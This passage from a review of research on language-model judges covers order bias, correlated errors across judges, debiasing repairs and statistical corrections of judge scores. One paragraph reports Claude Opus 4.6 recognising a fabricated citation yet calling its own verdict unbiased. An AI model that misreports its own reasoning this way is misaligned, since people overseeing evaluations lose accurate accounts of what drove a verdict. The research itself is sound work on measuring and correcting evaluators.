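Soumik found position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges. But Yin and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 500 pairs and found that the verdict stayed the same in only 87.4% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, 83.7% for Gemma 4 26B and 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b. These results can both be right because the two studies measured different things.

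Imagine two judges that each compare 100 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed.

| | Judge with a lean | Judge without a lean |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer wins in both orders | 80 pairs | 80 pairs |
| First slot wins in both orders | 20 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Second slot wins in both orders | 0 pairs | 10 pairs |
| Verdicts for the first slot | 60% | 50% |

Both judges change their verdict on 20% of pairs. The first has a position bias in the usual sense, since it favors one slot. The second is only unstable, because order affects its verdicts in different directions on different pairs and the effects cancel in the total.

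Claude Opus 4.6 looks like the second kind. *Reliability without Validity* measures the lean as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first slot. Claude's lean on MT-Bench was 0.4 percentage points. If it had the same lean on Yin and colleagues' pairs, the 12.6% of pairs with a changed verdict would split into about 6.7% for one slot and 5.9% for the other. For gpt-oss-120b, with a lean of 3.7 points, the split would be 13.7% and 6.3%.

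Soumik's test was also much easier, because both answers were identical and the judge could declare a tie. A low score therefore doesn't show how a judge behaves when two different answers are close. The same model can do well on one test and badly on the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lean of 12.5 points on MT-Bench, which corresponds to 0.25 on Soumik's scale. It gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers reran it on the same input, so rerunning alone would not have revealed the lean.

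Some instability is harmless, since a judge forced to choose between two equally good answers has no better one to pick. Yin and colleagues measured only whether the verdict changed, not which answer was better. On the equal-quality pairs in Yang and colleagues' study, doubling the baseline gives a rough consistency of 87% for LongCat-Flash-Chat, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54% for Llama 3.3 70B and 1% for the tiny Llama 3.2 3B, whose verdicts hardly depended on the answers.

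### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

Many judges explain their verdicts. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether those explanations reveal when bias played a part. They had small open models compare two summaries, one from a language model and one from an older program that extracts sentences. They kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels. The judge saw no labels, correct labels, swapped labels, or a credible-looking badge that carried no information.

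The judges shifted toward the labels and wrote reasons to match. If the summaries alone determined the verdict and the explanation, changing a label would affect neither. The researchers also checked whether the explanation changed in cases where swapping the labels left the verdict the same. Such a change would mean that the explanation responds to something that didn't alter the decision. It could also be harmless, since a judge may mention a label simply because it's there.

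A stronger model can also fail to identify its own bias. When Yin and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 review verdicts in which it had chosen an answer with an invented citation, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that a verdict was unbiased. Changing the suspected cue and running the judge again is a better check.

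### Mistakes that judges share

If each judge had its own biases, different judges would make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far this holds, and is the source of the often repeated estimate that nine frontier judges amount to about two independent votes. The nine models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They labeled 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority choice of 100 people.

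For each two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. With k judges and an average correlation of φ,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The number of effective votes was similar on two other sets of sentences (2.35 and 2.48) and on a task of choosing the better of two answers (1.99).

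Debatable gold labels may explain some of this overlap. If 45 people in 100 choose one label and 40 choose another, nine judges that pick the second are all marked wrong for a reasonable choice. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still amounted to only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli simulated panels of people by drawing ten labels per item from the human answers, and estimates that these panels amounted to between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes.

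Judges' errors were almost as correlated across model families (about 0.39) as within them (about 0.44). The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Errors may correlate across families because developers train models on text written by other models. Pombal and colleagues cite a finding that judges favor models trained on data those judges generated.

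*CARE*, a 2026 paper on combining judges' scores, attributes shared errors to common influences such as length, style and side effects of training. Length and style can't explain much of Kohli's main result, because the judges there labeled sentences rather than choosing between long and short answers. Those judges shared a tendency to see contradictions, which suggests that judges can have similar thresholds for applying a label as well as similar preferences. Wrongly answering "contradiction" made up 51% of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items.

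### What improves with capability

Stronger models improve most clearly at recognizing correct answers. *Reliability without Validity* compared 21 judges on JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness, and on MT-Bench, which uses human preference. Agreement with these labels ranged from 64.5% (Qwen 3 8B) to 96.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) on JudgeBench, but only from 78.8% to 85.1% on MT-Bench. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 were 29 percentage points apart on correctness but less than 2 points apart on human preference, so a developer who compared them only by agreement with people would see almost none of the difference in correctness.

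Order effects have probably shrunk too. The same paper cites earlier studies in which swapping the answers changed 25% to 50% of verdicts, compared with 13% to 20% for Yin and colleagues' three judges, though on different data. But a newer model can still be more biased than an older one in the same family. GPT-5.4 favored one answer position by 8.3 points on MT-Bench, compared with 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o.

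Having judges reason more doesn't reliably help. Pombal and colleagues found that raising reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following criteria. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike, and their effective number of independent votes fell from 2.18 to 1.94.

A judge also has to improve as the models it assesses improve, because a stronger model's mistakes can be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

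## What do the available repairs achieve, and what do they disturb?

Most repairs reduce the problem they target, but most also have drawbacks. Judging each pair in both orders turns some correct verdicts into ties. Asking a judge to reason first, or to check its own verdict for bias, usually helps and seldom does much harm. External critics and training against bias reduce the biases they target by more, but can make the judge worse in other ways. Panels of judges help less than their size suggests, because their members make many of the same errors.

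### Swapping the order, reasoning and rubrics

Soumik compared several repairs that need only a different prompt or an extra call to the judge:

- Swapping: the judge compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. If the same answer wins both times, it wins. Otherwise the result is a tie.
- Reasoning: the judge has to analyze the answers step by step before it gives a verdict.
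- Rubric: the judge scores the answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, then gives a verdict. The verdict doesn't have to follow from the scores.
- All three: one prompt asks for both reasoning and rubric scores, and the judge answers it twice, with the order swapped.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with people on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

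| Judge | Basic prompt | Swapping | Rubric | Reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The combination helped Claude most and did almost nothing for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 20 comparisons against the basic prompt, a few gains could look significant by chance. Soumik is inconsistent about how many gains remain significant after correcting for this, apparently because the paper uses two statistical tests. Based on the values in the paper's tables, Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gains from the combination remain significant under both tests, and Claude's gain from reasoning alone remains significant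 under one.

Soumik's headline result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the combination than any of the more expensive judges. Its lead over Claude was 6 items out of 400, well within the margin of error, but it matched Claude at about a fifteenth of the price, roughly $0.001 per verdict compared with $0.015.

### How forced ties lower accuracy

Swapping lowered the judges' accuracy on LLMBar, a set of adversarial pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. On 200 of these pairs, GPT-4o lost 11.1 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 7.5 and Llama 6.5. The other two judges lost 4.0 and 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

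This happens because a disagreement between the two orders counts as a tie. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs, each with a clear winner.

| What the judge does | Pairs | Correct with one order | Correct after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better answer in both orders | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Chooses the worse answer in both orders | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes its verdict with the order | 20 | about 10 | 0 (all ties) |
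| Total | 100 | about 80 | 70 |

If the judge saw each pair in only one order, it would get about half of the 20 unstable pairs right. Swapping the order turns all 20 into ties, which are always wrong on this test. On MT-Bench, people declared a tie in 97 of the 400 comparisons, so a forced tie was often the right verdict.

Whether the loss matters depends on how the developer handles the ties. In the example, 80 pairs still have a winner after swapping, and the judge is right on 87.5% of them, so a developer who sends the ties to a person gets more reliable verdicts on the rest. In a ranking that counts a tie as half a win, the better answers still earn 80 points out of 100, the same as their average before swapping. But a developer who needs a winner for every pair loses 10 correct verdicts.

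Reasoning alone did not have this drawback. It raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0% and that of three other judges by 3 to 4 points, and it left Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged. The combination that worked best on MT-Bench raised Claude's LLMBar accuracy only to 78.0% and lowered Llama's from 66.5% to 53.5%. Llama also lost 8 points with the rubric alone, so ties don't explain all of its decline.

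### Better agreement without less bias

Claude's gain on MT-Bench came mainly from declaring fewer ties. With the basic prompt, it called 98 of the 400 comparisons a tie, almost exactly as many as people did, but often not the same ones. With reasoning it declared only 14, so it must have agreed with people on at least 247 of the 303 comparisons in which they chose a winner, or 82%. With the basic prompt it could have agreed on at most 232 of them, or 77%. The gain didn't come from a weaker preference for markdown, since Claude's style score was +0.68 with the basic prompt and +0.73 with all three repairs.

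Reasoning alone reduced style bias, from +0.68 to +0.49 in Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five judges. That preference rose most in GPT-4o, from −0.04 to +0.26. The other increases were between 0.02 and 0.18, too small to mean much with 50 pairs. Soumik suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough.

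### Warnings and self-criticism

A judge may be able to discount a bias if the bias is described to it. Yin and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. A *warning* names and describes the bias in the prompt, before the judge sees the answers. In *self-criticism*, the judge gives a verdict under the standard prompt, analyzes whether a named bias influenced it, and then decides again. The researchers also tested an external critic, a separate model that writes the analysis in place of the judge.

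They tried each repair on three judges and seven types of bias, which makes 21 combinations. The table shows three of the seven types. For false authority and length, the figures are the share of correct verdicts. For order, they are the share of pairs in which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Test and judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-criticism | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
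| False authority, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| False authority, gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| False authority, Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Length, Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Length, gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| Length, Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |
| Order, Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 82.0% |
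| Order, gpt-oss-120b | 80.0% | 83.9% | 78.2% | 76.2% |
| Order, Gemma 4 26B | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% | 60.4% |

Self-criticism improved 20 of the 21 combinations, all except gpt-oss-120b's consistency under swapped order. Some improvements were tiny, such as two more correct verdicts out of 500 for Claude on confident wording. Warnings improved 13 combinations, worsened 7 and left 1 unchanged. No loss was larger than 2 points, but a warning about formatting slightly lowered accuracy in all three judges.

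Warnings worked better than self-criticism against false authority, correcting 62 of Claude's 106 errors compared with 28. When criticizing its own verdict, Claude tended to justify it even after recognizing the fake citation, whereas the warning came before Claude had given a verdict. Self-criticism was safer, though, because it overturned no correct verdicts, while the warning's totals imply that it overturned about three.

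Developers often don't know which bias to name. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, its accuracy on the length test rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when they named the bias. On false authority, its accuracy reached 80.8% with the general question and 84.4% with the bias named. Yin and colleagues call the general question nearly as effective, which is true for order and tone but not for length or false authority. Claude did better when given definitions of all seven biases, scoring 97.8% on length and 84.4% on false authority.

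These tests may overstate the benefit of both repairs. In every test except the one for order, the wrong answer is always the one with the suspect feature. A judge could therefore score higher by marking down any answer with a citation, without assessing either answer more carefully. The study can't detect this because it has no pairs in which the longer answer or the one with a citation is right. This is a risk with newer judges. Lukassen and colleagues found that several of them already penalize invented citations, even when the better answer contains them.

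In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) told judges to ignore citation formatting, source labels and the way an answer displays its evidence. Some test pairs had equivalent content, and others had small or moderate differences in quality that people had confirmed. The instruction could suppress the bias, but it could also make judges worse at detecting the real differences. They recommend reporting the reduction in bias together with the loss in ability to detect quality differences, the number of ties and the cost. Yin and colleagues didn't allow ties, so their results can't show whether a warning makes a judge more reluctant to choose a winner.

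### An external critic

The external critic in that comparison comes from Yang, Bao and colleagues' *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*. The critic reads the question, the answers, the judge's verdict and the name of the judge model, then writes an analysis and concludes whether the verdict is biased. If it finds bias, the judge reads the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the critic finds no bias or the process reaches the round limit.

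To train the critic, the researchers collected verdicts on ordinary items and on versions altered to trigger a bias. They labeled a verdict biased if the judge was right on the ordinary version and wrong on the altered one. A stronger model then explained each case, and the researchers kept only the explanations that reached the correct label. About 1,670 examples were enough to train critics of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four biases: length, order, popular opinion and emotional tone.

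The 8-billion-parameter critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the length test from 71.6% to 91.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 20.2% to 92.0%. But the length test is extreme, because the correct option is a bare final number and the wrong one is a full worked solution. On length-related items from two outside benchmarks, the same critic raised the average accuracy of eight judges by only 1 to 2 points. The 14-billion-parameter critic raised that average by 11 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

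The critic's analysis compares the answers in detail, so part of the gain may come from a second opinion on the answers themselves. When GPT-4o received only the critic's yes-or-no conclusion, its accuracy on the length test rose to 76.4%, an improvement about a quarter as large as with the full analysis.

Yang and colleagues also showed that a critic can learn a shortcut. They trained another version on the yes-or-no labels alone. It did well on the original test, where longer answers were always wrong, but its accuracy dropped to zero on a new set where longer answers were always right. The critic trained on explanations remained accurate on both sets.

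Even so, that critic had side effects in the newer comparison by Yin and colleagues. It raised Gemma's accuracy on the length test from 76.4% to 89.4%, but lowered Gemma's consistency under swapped order from 83.7% to 60.4%. The other two judges also became less consistent, possibly because the critic is shown only one order at a time and so can't check whether the verdict depends on the order. If it criticizes the verdict in one order but not the other, the judge may change only one of its two verdicts. In the original study, the critic improved consistency in all eight judges, but that study counted a pair as consistent only if both verdicts were also correct.

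The critic didn't transfer reliably to biases outside its training. It lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points in 5 of the 9 combinations of three judges and three such biases: false authority, confident wording and formatting. It helped all three judges with false authority, though less than a simple warning did. Yang and colleagues report that the critic takes about 1.5 seconds and costs about $0.002 per item.

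### Training the judge itself

Developers who control the judge's weights can train the bias out. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, the paper that introduced JudgeBiasBench, describes a method that starts from pairs of answers with a known preference. GPT-4o writes additional wrong answers that contain subtle errors but emphasize a feature suspected of biasing the judge, such as a confident tone or attractive formatting. GPT-4o then checks that the original good answer is still the best, and this check removes 11.9% of the new examples. The judge first trains on a small set of GPT-4o's written reasoning, then through reinforcement learning that gives it a point for each correct verdict.

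The researchers applied this to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The five columns of figures below show how often a bias overturned a correct verdict and how the judge did on four general benchmarks.

| Training | Correct verdicts overturned | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary pairs only | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
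| 1 biased pair per 4 ordinary | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| 2 biased pairs per 4 ordinary | 15.1% | 75.0% | 48.3% | 59.7% | 59.5% |
| 4 biased pairs per 4 ordinary | 11.9% | 75.2% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 56.5% |

More than a third of the improvement came from training on ordinary judging pairs. Adding one biased pair for every four ordinary ones halved the remaining errors but lowered scores on the general benchmarks by 1 to 4 points. Adding more biased pairs lowered those scores further without reducing bias any more.

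The trained judge may have overcorrected. Before training, it was right on 71.8% of the original items and 61.4% of the altered ones, as one would expect if the added features misled it. After training, it scored 72.1% on the originals and 77.4% on the altered items. A judge that ignored style should do about equally well on both, so the higher score on the altered items suggests that it learned to treat the added features as signs of a bad answer. In this test most of them were, except for statements of the writer's gender or race, which the researchers added to the better answer. Some newer reward models also overcorrected for length.

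### Panels and vetoes

Another approach is to combine several unmodified judges in the hope that their errors cancel. Kohli compared a nine-judge panel with its members on the three sets of sentences described earlier. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge. Methods that weight judges by their accuracy, or estimate each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters. The first five judges supplied about 90% of the panel's independent information.

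Comparing a panel with its best member is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs gold labels to know which judge is best. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues, in an influential 2024 proposal for panels, compared theirs with the average judge. On the first set, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member. A panel therefore protects a developer against choosing a poor judge but doesn't replace a good one.

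A majority vote is especially weak when most judges are lenient. In Jain and colleagues' study of programming feedback, a majority vote of 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto, which marks a comment as invalid if at least four judges reject it, rejected 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. The largest error in a model's estimated share of valid comments fell from 4.8 to 2.8 percentage points.

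The veto was also less affected by missing verdicts. Judges failed to return a usable label in 9.7% of cases. Before the researchers repaired most of these, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, while the veto's results barely changed after the repair.

However, the veto is better at estimating scores than at catching bad work. It let through more than two thirds of the invalid comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone rejected 53.5% of them, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, compared with 4.5% for the veto. The veto's estimates are close mainly because its two kinds of error cancel when about 94% of comments are valid, and for five of the six models in the test, the true share of valid comments was between 92.8% and 95.4%. If only half the comments were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82%. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four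 was the best number of votes.

### Correcting the scores with labeled examples

If the judges' error rates are known, a developer can correct the scores without changing any verdicts. Jain and colleagues did this with a regression on 196 acceptance rates, which came from 14 judges each assessing comments from 14 models. The formula given earlier relates each reported rate to the model's true share of valid comments and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The regression estimates each model's true share and each judge's sensitivity and specificity by finding the values that best reproduce the 196 rates while staying close to those known from human labels.

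Without any labels, the method failed, with a largest error of 15.8 points, because acceptance rates alone can't distinguish a good model from a lenient judge. With labels for one model's comments, the regression matched the veto. With labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points, but that left only one of the six labeled models for testing. The 1.2 points is therefore an average over six single-model tests, whereas the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors, so the regression's advantage is smaller than it looks.

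Labeling the comments of five models took about 200 hours of work. The method also assumes that a judge catches every model's errors equally well, which may not hold for a much stronger model, because its mistakes can be harder to spot. A corrected score still doesn't show which comments are wrong.

### Pulling judges toward their average

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, tried to correct judges without any human labels. Their method works on Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into a score for each player. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

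K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one comparison counts. Normally K is fixed. In UDA, a small neural network chooses K for each comparison and can soften the result, for example from 1 to 0.7. The network receives numerical summaries of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can detect when a judge may be favoring text that resembles its own. Training moves each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

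UDA was tested on ten models that judged one another's answers. On 100 new questions, it reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63.4% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.651 to 0.812. But averaging the judges' ratings without UDA gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings. UDA is more useful for improving a single judge after training, when running the whole panel costs too much.

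Agreement between judges is also a poor substitute for accuracy. When the researchers removed the information about the judge's own answer, the judges agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human judgments fell to 0.510, below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share, such as the one many judges have about markdown.

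### The repairs side by side

The costs in the table are relative to one call to one judge.

| Repair | What it improved | What it worsened | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order | Agreement with people, clearly in one of five judges | Accuracy on adversarial pairs, by 6.5 to 11.1 points in three judges | Two calls |
| Reasoning first | Claude's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial pairs; style bias in some judges | Preference for length, mainly in GPT-4o | One longer call |
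| Rubric | Little | Llama's accuracy on adversarial pairs, by 8 points | One longer call |
| Swapping, reasoning and rubric | Claude's agreement with people, from 58.0% to 69.5% | Accuracy of three judges on adversarial pairs | Two longer calls |
| Warning | False authority, by 12 to 24 points | Small losses in 7 of 21 combinations; possibly the ability to detect real differences | A few lines in the prompt |
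| Self-criticism | 20 of 21 combinations | gpt-oss-120b's consistency, by 1.8 points | At least one extra call |
| External critic | Length bias, by 2 to 13 points in recent judges | Consistency under swapped order in all three judges | A trained critic and extra calls |
| Training against bias | Overturned verdicts, from 26.9% to 10.8% | General accuracy, by 1 to 4 points compared with ordinary training | Training data and access to the weights |
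| Majority vote | Protection against a poor choice of judge | Accuracy compared with the best judge, on two of three tasks | One call per judge |
| Veto by 4 of 14 judges | Invalid comments caught, from 19.2% to 30.9% | Rejects 4.5% of valid comments | 14 calls and labels to set the threshold |
| Regression on human labels | Error in estimated scores, down to 1.2 points | Nothing measured, but individual verdicts stay wrong | Many judges and up to 200 hours of labeling |
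| UDA | Correlation with people, from 0.651 to 0.812 | Can reinforce a bias that most judges share | A panel of judges for training |

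## Can human labels correct a biased judge's scores?

Human labels can remove most of the bias from a judge's average score, because they show how often the judge errs in each direction. But the correction magnifies random error, and with a weak judge the result can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the judge's error rates differ between two models, applying the same correction to both scores can make the comparison worse. The correction does not change individual verdicts.

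### The correction formula

Let w be the true share of good answers and p the share that the judge reports as good. As shown earlier,

p = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × (1 − specificity).

Collecting the terms with w gives p = w × J + 1 − specificity, where J is Youden's J. Solving for w gives the correction:

w = (p + specificity − 1) / J

For example, the judge in the first table had a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a reported pass rate of 66%. The formula gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.60, which is the true pass rate.

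Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. A developer estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a *calibration set*, answers that both people and the judge have assessed.

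The paper simulated a judge with the same two rates, using 1,000 verdicts and a calibration set of 200. About 95% of the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate, while intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. In a test on votes from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials for each of six models. But these intervals averaged 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

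### What dividing by J costs

The intervals are wide because the formula divides by J, which magnifies any error in the numbers that go into it. The approximate variance of the corrected score is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − w)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + w² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. The first term comes from the limited number of verdicts. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge's specificity and sensitivity.

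The lenient judge of programming feedback described earlier has a sensitivity of 96%, a specificity of 25% and a J of 0.21. When 92.5% of comments are valid, it marks 94.4% as valid, and the formula corrects that to 92.5%. With 1,000 verdicts, the standard error of the raw score is 0.7 points. Dividing by J multiplies that error by almost five, to 3.5 points. People could reach the same precision by labeling about 58 comments.

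That calculation assumes we know the judge's error rates exactly. If we had estimated the sensitivity from the calibration set as 95% instead of 96%, the corrected score would be 97.1%. At 94%, it would be 102%, which is impossible. Errors of this size are likely, because 200 comments drawn at random would include only about 185 valid ones, so the sensitivity estimate would have a standard error of 1.4 points.

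A developer with 200 human labels could ignore the judge and report the share of those 200 answers that are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when correcting the judge's scores gives a more precise estimate, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to be right at least 85% of the time when half the answers are good, and 93% of the time when nine in ten are. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

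### Getting more from the same labels

The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to measure the judge's errors, although the labels are also direct evidence about the share of good answers. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that evidence too. In its simplest form, it measures how much the judge overstates the score on the labeled answers and subtracts that amount from the judge's score on the rest.

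A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human labels and adjusts for whether the unlabeled answers look better or worse to the judge than the labeled ones:

estimate = human score on labeled answers + λ × (judge's score on unlabeled answers − judge's score on labeled answers)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ is zero and only the human score is left. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. It also shows that, for yes-or-no labels and under the paper's general assumptions, no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ.

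The table shows the approximate standard error with 200 human labels and unlimited verdicts, based on the published variance formulas. The first judge is the lenient one above. The second is the judge from the first table, when 60% of answers are good.

| Method | Judge with J = 0.21 | Judge with J = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.5 points | 4.4 points |
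| PPI++ | 1.8 points | 2.7 points |

For both judges, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than the labels alone. With PPI++, 200 labels give the same precision as about 212 labels alone with the lenient judge and about 325 with the better one.

The older Rogan–Gladen formula has an advantage when the share of good answers in the calibration set differs from the share in the answers being scored. Suppose a developer builds a calibration set in which half the comments are invalid, to study the lenient judge's mistakes. The judge accepts 85.5% of that set, which overstates the valid share by 35.5 points. Simple prediction-powered inference would subtract 35.5 points from the 94.4% reported on ordinary comments, giving 58.9%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would still give 92.5%, because it uses the calibration set only to estimate how often the judge accepts valid and invalid comments. Prediction-powered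 inference therefore needs labels from a random sample of the answers being scored, or from a known sampling scheme so that it can adjust for the difference.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having the judge score every answer and people score a subsample that overrepresents the types of answer for which the judge predicts human ratings poorly. Since the researchers choose the sampling rates, they can correct for the imbalance.

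### Why a judge can't replace most of the labels

If a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved this in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*.

A judge's verdicts can reduce the number of gold labels needed to reach a given precision. The reduction depends on the correlation ρ between the verdicts and the gold labels, and is at most a fraction ρ², even with unlimited verdicts and the best possible method. For the lenient judge of programming feedback, ρ² is 0.058, so the verdicts can reduce the number of labels by at most about 6%.

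Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers to find. The reduction in human labels needed depends on how those mistakes are divided between good and bad answers.

| The judge's 100 mistakes | Answers rejected | Of those, truly bad | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false rejections | 200 | 100 | 44% |
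| Half of each kind | 100 | 50 | 20% |
| All false acceptances | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Even in the first case, only half of the rejected answers are bad. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, and all the judge's mistakes were again false rejections, the saving would be 49.5%. A judge's high accuracy doesn't help if the model is just as accurate, because the judge's mistakes are then as common as the failures it is supposed to count.

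The proof covers yes-or-no scores and labels sampled at random. It assumes that the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades. The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a strong judge grades a weaker model. For example, the success and failure rates that Sun and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge of agents imply a possible saving of about 63%. That judge was right about 90% of the time, while the agents succeeded in only 43% of runs.

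Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible saving on two benchmarks, with models from 2024 and earlier. It was below half except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving somewhat, but it was still below half when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

### How judge errors reverse a comparison

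If a judge has the same error rates for two models, it shrinks the gap between their scores, as shown earlier, but keeps the models in the right order. A developer who only wants to know which model is better may therefore not need to correct the scores, only to collect enough verdicts to detect the smaller gap.

A judge whose error rates differ between two models can rank the weaker one higher. For example, it might accept 96% of good answers from both models but a larger share of the weaker model's bad answers, because that model's mistakes are harder to spot.

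| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 90% | 80% |
| Bad answers accepted | 75% | 95% |
| Judge's raw score | 93.9% | 95.8% |
| Score corrected with the stronger model's error rates | 90% | 99% |

The raw scores put the weaker model ahead by 1.9 points. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates measured on the stronger model increases that false lead to 9 points, because the correction formula divides the gap by 0.21.

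A judge's own lack of knowledge can have the same effect. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. Model A matches the key on the 80 questions that it and the judge both get right and the 15 that they both get wrong, so it scores 95. Model B scores 85, although it answers 10 more questions correctly than model A. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal happens whenever the questions have two possible answers and the models get right everything the judge does. Real models don't fit that pattern exactly, but the ranking of ten leading models still changed substantially when Dorner's team graded them with Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were correct.

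They also showed that a judge's overall agreement with the gold labels guarantees little about its scores. A judge that agrees 85% of the time could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information about its errors, we could trust its ranking of two models only if they were more than 30 points apart.

### Reusing one calibration for several models

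Labeling answers from every model is expensive, so developers have a reason to use the same error rates for a judge across all models, as Jain and colleagues did in their regression. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when the rates differ between models.

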